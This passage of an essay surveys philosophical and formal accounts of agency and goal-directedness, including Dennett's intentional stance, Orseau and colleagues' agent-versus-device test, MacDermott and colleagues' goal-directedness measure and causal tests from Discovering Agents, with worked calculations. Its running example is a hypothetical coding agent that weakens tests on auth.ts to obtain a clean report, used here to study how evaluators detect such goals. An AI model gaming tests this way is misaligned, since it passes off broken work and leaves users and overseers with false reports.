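Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from the same account and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

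The clearest case is the agent's boundary, which can be drawn in more than one place. A person feeling their way with a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick. In a learning program that uses a neural network, the boundary could go around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that quantities such as the program's best possible policy can change with the boundary.

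Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Abel and colleagues take this point from work on discovering agents in such models, which found that an agent can show up under one choice of variables but not another.

On goals, they imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One could say that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, but one could equally say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A result from reinforcement learning makes the point more precise. If we try to infer what reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour alone, we can never rule out a reward of zero for every outcome, because anything the system did would earn the same total and so be optimal. The observer therefore has to add some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or, as Dennett proposed,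 for useful descriptions.

Adaptation has the same problem as Menace. Whether a program with a fixed rule for each input is adaptive depends on whether any change in its output counts as adapting, or only a change in the rule.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is more than they show. An observer has to choose, but some choices may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues concede that they don't know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Speed in physics also depends on a frame, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and nobody can yet do that for agency.

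Barandiaran and colleagues would object most strongly to the claim about boundaries. They argue that if a system is an individual only because an observer picks it out, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. They instead draw the boundary around processes that depend on each other and would run down in isolation, and treat the rest as environment. This answers much of Abel and colleagues' argument in the case of a bacterium. An observer still has to choose to look at chemical reactions rather than atoms or ecosystems, but the dependencies between those reactions then determine the boundary.

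A coding agent has no such network of processes to settle its boundary, so the argument for frames applies to it more strongly. Two people who disagree about whether it is an agent may have drawn the boundary in different places, one around the model alone and the other around the model and harness together. They should first say which boundary they are using.

### The case for putting intention back

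Some recent writers reject definitions of agency that leave out intention. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that agency begins when action is organised around an aim, and that combining a model, memory, tools and a feedback loop doesn't produce it. He requires five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and what he calls affective-conative inference, which weighs what matters in the present situation. On his account, a system that lacks any of these isn't an agent, however capable it is.

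Dias Ferreira's main example is a personal assistant that receives three notifications at about the same time: a critical warning from an important system at the user's workplace, messages from the family about a school event, and a health alert that the user has been still for hours. The work warning should come first. But if the family's messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, those should come first instead. An assistant that passed on all three in the order they arrived would have made no error in perception or tool use, but Dias Ferreira would say that it had failed to judge what mattered.

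Dias Ferreira draws on Bratman to explain what intention adds. Unlike even a strong desire, an intention limits what the agent considers later, helps it coordinate with others and keeps its behaviour organised over time. Computer scientists built this idea into programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Dias Ferreira thinks they left out what determines when a standing intention should lead to behaviour, since the intention alone doesn't determine this.

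The example shows that a good assistant needs priorities that last, but not that these must be intentions in more than a functional sense. A harness could store the commitment "protect the family's safety", give it to the model with every new message and block any step that conflicts with it. An evaluator could then check whether the commitment survives distractions and excludes incompatible options, as Bratman said an intention does. If that is all "intent" means, a programmer could replace it with "stored commitments that limit later steps" and lose little. If it means more, Dias Ferreira would need to say what else to look for. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but he says that we never observe agency directly and infer it from patterns of behaviour over time, so evidence could still bear on the question.

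List defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. To find out whether an AI system is one, he would ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it that way. He doesn't think pointing out that the system is only a computer settles the question. Dennett observed that a person is an assembly of about a hundred trillion mindless cells. If people can still have intentions, then being made of circuits doesn't rule out a machine having them.

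List asks whether AI could have free will, which he thinks requires more than intention. The system must also have alternative courses of action and causal control, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. Courts already rely on something like this when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. For the coding agent, causal control would mean that some state about the tests made the difference to the edit, and that a different state would have produced a different edit.

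That claim could turn out to be true of one system and false of another with the same tools and the same loop. This is a better reason for engineers to leave intention out of their definition than the belief that machines can't have intentions. If the definition required intention, nobody could call a system an agent before finding out whether it had any. Ruling intention out would settle that question by definition, without any investigation of the system.

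## Testing whether a goal helps to predict behaviour

An observer can investigate whether a system has a goal without looking inside it, by checking whether attributing the goal makes its behaviour easier to predict. This is the idea behind the intentional stance, and two groups of researchers have turned it into a calculation.

### Being predictable and having beliefs

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance works it out from the system's materials and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the system will do what its designers meant it to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has had a chance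 to learn, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. People take this stance when they expect a coding agent to open auth.ts after its tests fail.

Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that having them consists of nothing more than being predictable in this way.

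This seems to count every object as having beliefs and desires. He considers the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. But we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to match, so attributing them to the lectern adds no predictive power.

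Robert Nozick raised the harder problem that beliefs may only be an aid for observers with limited powers, since Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would have no use for them. Dennett replied that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, because each would have been a way of ordering those shares. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

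A thermostat only just qualifies as a system with beliefs and goals. One of its states could be called the belief that the room is too cold, but the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different equipment. Dennett thinks that such a state comes to be about something more definite as the system gains more ways of sensing and acting, because fewer such substitutions would then work. On his view, a thermostat and a person differ enormously, but only in degree.

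### Whether the pattern is only a convenience

*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a critique, quotes an earlier passage in which Dennett wrote that whether to treat an object as having beliefs can be "settled pragmatically", without reference to whether it really has them. This makes attributing beliefs sound like a mere convenience. Dennett had already answered that charge in *Real Patterns* (1991) with an account of what makes any pattern real.

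In "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each. The same program produced them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and then adding random noise, more in some frames than in others. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, it takes far fewer bits to say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and list the exceptions. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that describing it this way saves nothing. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

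Assuming that a system has a goal can greatly reduce the work needed to predict its behaviour. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule, and it is possible in principle to build a chess computer out of them. An observer could use the rule to predict every cell exactly, but would have to track trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. If the observer knew that the grid was playing chess, they could look for white's best move instead. This would take almost no work by comparison, though the prediction might be wrong, since the program may play badly.

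Dennett concedes that convenience plays some part in this. Suppose that Brown and Jones both interpret a woman named Ella, and both predict most of what she does. In the few cases where they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other. Dennett holds that if neither can improve on this record, no deeper fact settles which of them has described her real beliefs, and the observer can choose either interpretation. It is still an objective fact that each interpretation predicts well.

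### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule that connects inputs to outputs. They call it an agent when they describe it by a goal and assume that it mostly acts to reach that goal. Under either hypothesis, one can calculate how probable the system's actual moves were, which is the likelihood of those moves. If an observer starts by thinking the two hypotheses equally probable, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

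```
P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)
```

M_device is the likelihood averaged over many possible rules, and M_agent is the likelihood averaged over the possible goals and over how often the system might make a mistake.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it and which way it last moved. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons.

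Suppose the triangle has just moved right along a corridor, and six more moves to the right would bring it to the red balloon. The other three balloons are somewhere to its left.

Under the device hypothesis, the observer doesn't know the rule in advance, so the first move to the right has a probability of 1/4. Each move to the right that the observer sees in this situation raises the probability of the next one, to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and then 5/8. At the sixth move, there is a balloon in front of the triangle, which is a new situation for a device, so the probability returns to 1/4.

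```
M_device = (1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8) × 1/4 = 1/224 ≈ 0.0045
```

If the triangle is an agent heading for the red balloon, all six of its moves are the best available. The observer doesn't know how reliably it makes the best move, so it gives the successive moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 6/7, and their product is 1/7. If the triangle is heading for one of the other balloons, all six moves are mistakes, each one of three possible. Each goal has a weight of 1/4.

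```
M_agent = 1/4 × [ 1/7 + 3 × 1/7 × (1/3)^6 ] ≈ 0.0359

P(agent | moves) = 0.0359 / (0.0359 + 0.0045) ≈ 0.89
```

The probability changes along the way as follows.

| Moves made | M_device | M_agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.0045 | 0.0359 | 89% |

The evidence for a goal builds slowly at first because the simple rule "keep going right" also fits the early moves. It jumps at the last move, which an observer who assumes the goal can predict with some confidence. An observer looking for a rule has no earlier case of the triangle facing a balloon to predict from.

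Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative natural logarithms of the likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost certainly a device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost certainly an agent |
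| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 92% device |

The third path shows that an agent needn't be efficient. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy route to it is unlikely to be an accident. Neither hypothesis predicts random moves well, so the 92% in the last result means only that the device hypothesis predicts them slightly better than the other. The test will still give a system that fits neither description a probability of being an agent.

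### How far a goal improves on chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) cites the same idea of Dennett's but compares the goal with chance instead of with a rival mechanism. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it noisily pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses among its options at random, with equal probability.

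A goal here is a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For every level of success at U, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This gives a range of model policies, from one that pursues U perfectly to one that ignores it, and none of them includes any regularity that the goal doesn't require. The score uses whichever model best predicts the system:

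```
MEG_U(π) = max over π' of  E_π [ Σ_D ( log π'(D | s_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]
```

π is the system's actual policy and π' ranges over the models. D is a decision, s_D is the information on which it can depend and n_D is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the system actually does.

In the simplest example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves one way or the other. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.9, while even choice gives it 0.5. Using logarithms to base 2, so that the result is in bits:

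```
towards the cheese (90%):  log2(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ +0.85
away from it (10%):        log2(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −2.32

MEG = 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits
```

An overconfident model that gave the cheese a probability of 0.99 would do worse, gaining only 0.32 bits, because the mouse's occasional wrong turns would lower its score sharply. A mouse that chooses evenly scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

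A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because the models include policies that systematically do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers can make the score negative in such cases.

They also tested the measure in a small grid world, where a program had to reach a goal while wind blew it towards a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (in natural-logarithm units), because more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence that a program was aiming for the goal. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the same behaviour. The resulting scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the program kept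 heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this better. These scores are only lower bounds, since the search may miss the best utility function.

### Some goal fits any behaviour

For any series of actions, one can invent a utility function that gives a point only for that series. A program that edits a file, deletes it and prints the date would then perfectly pursue the goal of doing those three things. As in the lectern example, the goal is chosen to match the behaviour.

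MacDermott and colleagues answer that the utility function should depend on outcomes and not on the system's own actions. They concede that without this restriction, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be uninformative. Orseau and colleagues instead penalise complicated utility functions in the most general version of their test.

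The measure also deals with Abel and colleagues' point about a reward of zero for everything. Any behaviour is consistent with such a reward, but the reward doesn't help to predict what a system will do. It favours no action over another, so the best prediction it supports is an even choice among actions, and the score for that utility function is always 0.

However, it isn't always clear where an action ends and its outcome begins. When a coding agent edits auth.ts, the immediate outcome is the new text of the file. An agent that always made the same edit would get the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly that text. The test report is a better choice of outcome, because many edits lead to the same report. If two of an agent's eight possible edits make the tests pass and it always makes one of those two, it scores log2(8/2), or 2 bits. If six of the eight would pass, an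 agent that always makes a passing edit scores only about 0.4 bits.

### The choice of hypotheses

The result for the corridor path depends heavily on the list of possible goals. Suppose that the observer allows for 100 goals instead of four, and that all except the red balloon are to the left. Each goal now has a weight of 1/100. The probability that the triangle is an agent drops from 89% to 27%, although it has made the same six moves.

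In an experiment by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle seemed to head for a magenta balloon and then turned towards a green one. They scored how well treating the triangle as a device or as an agent predicted this path, with lower scores being better. The device scored 64.5 and an agent that had to keep one goal throughout scored 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. When they allowed agents to change goals, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent. They treated changes of goal as improbable, and increasingly so as the run went on. Without a penalty for switching, nearly any path would look like a series of briefly held goals.

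Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or only to stop being hungry, and these goals are hard to distinguish in general. They also consider a maze without cheese, where nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so its score is 0 even if it is searching as hard as Scheffler's prospector.

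MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They say their score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that it measures evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a system lacks a goal. Although the fit depends on a model, it isn't subjective, because two observers who agree on the variables, goals and weights will get the same number from the same behaviour, and an observer who changes the list of goals has to do so openly. This dependence matters most when reasonable lists lead to opposite conclusions, as in the corridor. A longer path often helps in such cases, because the initial weights matter less as evidence accumulates, but it can't help if the right goal isn't on the list.

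### When a mechanism predicts just as well

A thermostat's behaviour can be predicted either from the rule "heat if the room is below the set temperature" or from the goal of keeping the room near that temperature. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline between device and agent.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't show this tie, because it compares the goal only with chance. A thermostat that heats exactly when it should scores 1 bit per decision, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. A high score therefore rules out aimless behaviour, such as that of the random generator in a coding harness, but it doesn't show that a goal predicts behaviour better than a simple rule does.

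Comparing agents with devices takes simple rules into account only to the extent that the observer gives them weight. In the corridor example, the observer spread the weight over a vast number of rules. If the observer had given half of it to the single rule "always move right", the probability that the system was an agent would have been 7%.

Still, a goal is sometimes a simpler description than a mechanical one. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A system that only reacts can therefore be easier to predict from a goal than from its mechanism. The same is probably true of the model in a coding agent, since nobody has a short rule that connects three failing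 tests to a request for auth.ts.

Every computable agent is also a device in one sense, because a program that works out the best move and makes it is a rule from inputs to outputs. Orseau and colleagues point out that if an observer considers all computable rules, describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount, the length of the program that interprets goals. They suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute, which makes it less effective to redescribe an agent as a device. A result in favour of "agent" therefore means that describing the system by its goal is simpler, not that the system has no mechanism.

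### The goal as a hypothesis

The goal in Zhang and colleagues' formula for stability was the evaluator's standard, and a system that did something else had failed. In these two tests, the goal is a hypothesis about the system, and the system's behaviour can be evidence against that hypothesis. The robot that always drives to the kitchen scored zero for missing the bedroom, but a search over utility functions for different rooms could find that the goal of reaching the kitchen predicts its movements very well.

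Both tests still need a goal. The first compares its list of balloons with the device hypothesis, and the second compares a utility function with chance. But they replace the word "wants" with a claim about prediction. Instead of "The triangle wants the red balloon", they say that its moves are easier to predict if one assumes that it usually takes the shortest way to the red balloon. On Dennett's view, this replacement loses nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor would say that it leaves out the main thing, because he thinks beliefs and desires are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. For him, good predictions could at most be evidence of such structures.

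Neither test requires an intention in Bratman's sense of a commitment that rules out other options. The penalty for changing goals comes closest, since it favours systems that keep the same goal, but a system could keep a goal without committing to it.

The auth.ts run fits both the goal of a correct program and the goal of a clean test report, so an evaluator would need other tasks to tell the two goals apart. Suppose weakening the test is much easier than repairing the program on 20 tasks, and the agent weakens it on 18 of them. The goal of getting a clean report with the least work then scores 0.53 bits per task, and the goal of a correct program scores −0.53, where the minus sign means the agent did worse than chance at that goal.

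This would give users a good reason to expect more weakened tests on similar tasks, but little basis for predicting behaviour on very different ones. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal can predict behaviour well in the conditions tested merely because it tends to accompany the system's real goal. They suggest that intervening on the system's circumstances, as causal tests of agency do, may distinguish the two.

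## Testing whether a system would adapt to different consequences

An experimenter can distinguish a system's real goal from one that merely tends to accompany it by changing what the system's actions cause and seeing whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

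Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be no bigger. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices covers only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

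### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a heater is on or how warm the room is. An arrow from the heater to the temperature means the temperature would change if someone switched the heater on or off and held every other variable fixed. Setting a variable from outside in this way is called an intervention, and its results can differ from what observation alone would suggest. A falling barometer often precedes rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't make it rain, so a causal graph of the two would have no arrow from the barometer to the rain.

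An ordinary graph shows that the heater affects the temperature but not how. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on the variables that point to it. Replacing the heater with a cooling unit changes the temperature's mechanism, because switching the device on now makes the room colder, whereas carrying a block of ice into the room just changes the temperature once.

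A system's policy is the mechanism behind its choices. One way to test whether the system is an agent is to check whether its policy changes when another mechanism changes.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

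The choice affects the mouse's position, and the position affects whether it gets the cheese. The three mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice (p) and the placing of the cheese (q). If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

```
p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
```

Changing either p or q reverses the best choice, and changing both restores it.

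| p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

An experimenter who didn't know that the mouse wanted cheese could discover it as follows:

1. Find the arrows between the ordinary variables by changing one at a time and holding the rest fixed. This gives choice → position → cheese.
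2. Do the same with the mechanisms. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse's policy changes from right to left, so there is an arrow from the placing of the cheese to the policy. Changing the ice reveals another.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, for instance by always carrying it to the same square. If the policy responded to the cheese because of what the choice could achieve, it now stops responding.
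4. Restore that link and make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The policy stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the graph, so the policy's response to the cheese passes this check.
5. Label the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese a utility.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues suggest placing it in the grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier trials, and measuring its policy once the learning has settled. If a change affects only one later trial, the policy has no time to adapt. The experimenter can use this procedure as a practical substitute for the idea that the mouse is "aware" of the change.

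Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent maximises its expected utility under every intervention. The proof starts from a system that already contains decisions and utilities, so it shows that the experiments would find such agents, but not that everything they identify as an agent should count as one. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the cheese were missing from the diagram, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility.

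### Whether the system or its maker adapts

If someone replaces a heater with a cooling unit, an ordinary thermostat still switches the unit on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat's rule doesn't change, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the cooling unit would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

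They treat systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy generally doesn't, because it is frozen after training. They admit that having to consider a system's creation may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from how they were created.

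This answer is less helpful for the thermostat than for the trained system. The thermostat's creation includes designers who intended it to keep a room warm. By the same reasoning, the rock becomes part of an agent if a plumber selected it, since the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. In both cases a person's intention explains the adaptation. Training is a better example of adaptation towards an outcome without an intention behind every change, because people choose the reward but an algorithm makes the adjustments.

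Which system to test also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why a coding agent tends to repair programs should include its training in the system. A user whose tools change after the agent's release needs to know whether the released agent will adapt without further training.

Even then, there can be more than one correct way to draw the boundary. Kenton and colleagues analyse a program in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. In a detailed graph, they are two agents. The critic's policy responds to how actions affect the environment, while the actor's responds directly only to the critic's ratings. In a coarser graph, they are one agent that pursues reward. Both graphs are accurate, but an engineer who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence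 the reward.

### A test for a coding agent

In a hypothetical test, a coding agent's task requires it to keep its edit. It has two tools for finishing the edit, "save", which keeps it, and "revert", which discards it. An evaluator swaps what the tools do and separately varies what their descriptions say.

| Descriptions | Effects | First request, if it follows the descriptions | Later requests, if it adapts to results |
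|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Save | Save |
| Swapped | Swapped | Revert | Revert |
| Normal | Swapped | Save | Revert |
| Swapped | Normal | Revert | Save |

In the second row, the agent is told about the change before it is tested. Success there doesn't by itself show that its behavior depends on the actual effects, because it may only be following the text. In the third row, the agent isn't told, so no system could be expected to get the first request right. That row tests whether the agent changes its requests after finding that its edit has disappeared. The fourth row tests whether it can abandon a false description.

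The evaluator also needs two controls. The first renames the tools without changing what they do. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) does this with software that translates the new names back into the old ones. An agent that fails after this change was relying on familiar names. In the second control, the harness keeps every edit whichever tool runs, which corresponds to carrying the mouse to the same square. An agent that chooses by consequences then no longer has a reason to prefer one tool.

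To test the model alone, the evaluator gives it a context and examines a single output. If the model's weights are fixed, it can respond to a change in the tool if the context describes the change, but not to a secret change, because it never receives the tool's results.

The harness closes this gap by returning the results to the model. The model's weights remain frozen, but its next output can differ because the context now shows that "save" lost the edit. As with the matchbox machine Menace, an observer may describe this either as a changed policy or as one fixed rule receiving new input. The agent will repeat the mistake in a fresh run unless the harness has stored a note about it. A programmer could also make the harness detect the swap and correct the requests itself, so that the combined system would adapt while the model's outputs stayed the same.

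Published experiments cover parts of this design. The closest is *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), in which tool names don't reveal what the tools do and the link between tools and effects can change. Leading models discovered the tools well at first but struggled to adapt when the link changed. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes successful runs, finds an assumption behind the agent's strategy, such as a folder it can write to, and makes that assumption false without telling the agent. The agent can still solve the task, but only in another way.

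Tool descriptions also have a large effect of their own. For one model, *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that replacing a tool's description reduced success more than removing a tool or adding a fake one, which lowered it by only about five percentage points. In *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025), the best tool became available only partway through a 28-turn experiment. A model with detailed descriptions had largely adapted by turn 17, while one with only the tools' names took longer and made worse choices in the meantime.

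Poor adaptation in such experiments doesn't prove that an agent has no goal, because the agent may have failed to work out what changed, like a mouse that hasn't yet noticed the ice.

The causal test can also help with the auth.ts run, which fits both the goal of a correct program and the goal of a clean test report. An evaluator could make the report show success whatever the program does, tell the agent so, and then vary which edits repair the program. If the agent still chose the edits that repair it, correctness would matter to the agent apart from its effect on the report. If not, correctness was probably only a means to a clean report. Telling the agent that the report is fake might also hint at what the evaluator wants, so the evaluator would need to control for the wording.

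### What adaptation requires an agent to have learned

An agent that copes with many changes seems to need some knowledge of how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If its regret stays low under a large enough set of interventions on the environment, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its policies. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

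The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. As a simple example, suppose that someone can bet at even odds on rain or on dry weather, and that the chance of rain, r, is 0.3. The organiser announces that with probability m the result will count as rain whatever the weather. A perfect bettor switches from "dry" to "rain" when:

```
m + (1 − m) × r = 0.5
```

With r = 0.3, the bettor switches at m = 2/7, or about 0.29. An observer who sees the switch at that point can work out that r is 0.3 without any weather records. Richens and Everitt do this for whole networks of variables, including some that the agent never observes.

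Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what has changed. Adapting to an unknown change is at least as hard, so it requires at least the same knowledge. A more serious limit is that the agent's decision can't affect its utility by changing the environment. This excludes the mouse, whose choice changes its position, and every coding agent that edits files. They expect the result can be extended to such cases.

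Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents whose actions change their environment, but they consider adaptation to new goals instead of new conditions. A goal in their theorem can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must reach every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most:

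```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for n = 11 and 0.06 for n = 101. An agent that can handle longer sequences must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities.

An observer can adapt the method to the icy floor. Suppose the mouse tries to go right 20 times, starting from the middle each time, and chooses between two goals, "at most r attempts succeed" and "more than r succeed". Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A perfect agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 15, because the chance of at most 14 successes is 38% and the chance of at most 15 is 59%. The observer divides 15 by 20 and gets 0.75, the true probability of not slipping.

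Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Even so, the recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Such an agent needs to identify which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work, so an observer can't recover the probabilities from its policy.

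### Whether this means an internal representation

The word "contain" in the 2025 title is easy to misread. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy encodes a world model, but they say this doesn't show what the agent uses the model for or what it knows. For example, if an enormous table listed the best action for every history and every goal, an observer could calculate the slipperiness of the ice from it, although no entry would stand for the ice. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs required matching structures in the brain, so he would not have accepted such a table as evidence of a belief about the ice.

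Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goal concerns the real state of the world, which the agent may not see. In the proof, the best agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. The term "world model" suggests a more detailed inner picture than this.

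A neural network's internal activations must contain the information, since they determine the policy, but information can be present without controlling behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that editing a model's written reasoning strongly changed which actions it favoured, while editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive the model was had much less effect.

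The definition in "Discovering Agents" also requires much less than these theorems assume. A thermostat could have an extra rule to do the opposite whenever its last action made the error larger. It would then adapt to the cooling unit without help from its designers, but it would contain almost no other information about the room. The rule would probably fail if the heater took an hour to have any effect. Someone can therefore accept the causal definition without accepting that every agent has a rich internal model.

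Richens and colleagues start from a policy and its goals and recover a model of the world, so the theorems don't identify a goal either. Recovering the goal would require starting from the policy and the model.

### Whether the counterfactual removes the goal

The short definition doesn't mention goals, but "adapt" normally means changing in a way that serves some purpose. The experiments don't depend on this meaning, because they test only whether the policy changes when consequences change and whether it stops changing when the choice has no effect.

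This second check excludes the program that picks its next tool by an arbitrary formula. If the formula used the cheese's position, the program's choices would keep changing with that position even when its choices made no difference. The engineers' definition could exclude that program only if somebody had supplied a success condition beforehand. For this check, the experimenter has to include the right variables but doesn't have to say which outcome counts as success.

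The experimenter still has to assume a goal for the system when interpreting the result. A mouse that always avoided cheese would produce the same arrows as one that sought it, so the graph shows that cheese guides the mouse's policy but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. A program could also pass both checks while pursuing nothing, if it tested whether its choice affects the cheese and, only if so, applied an arbitrary formula. The assumption that agents maximise expected utility rules out such a program, but maximising expected utility is itself a goal, stated mathematically.

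The definition is more successful at avoiding intention. Kenton and colleagues introduce agents as systems moved by reasons, but they put "knew" and "expects it" in quotation marks, and their experiments replace both with a policy that changes after suitable trials. The procedure does not require the kind of commitment Bratman described, so a system that abandons its plan whenever conditions change could easily pass.

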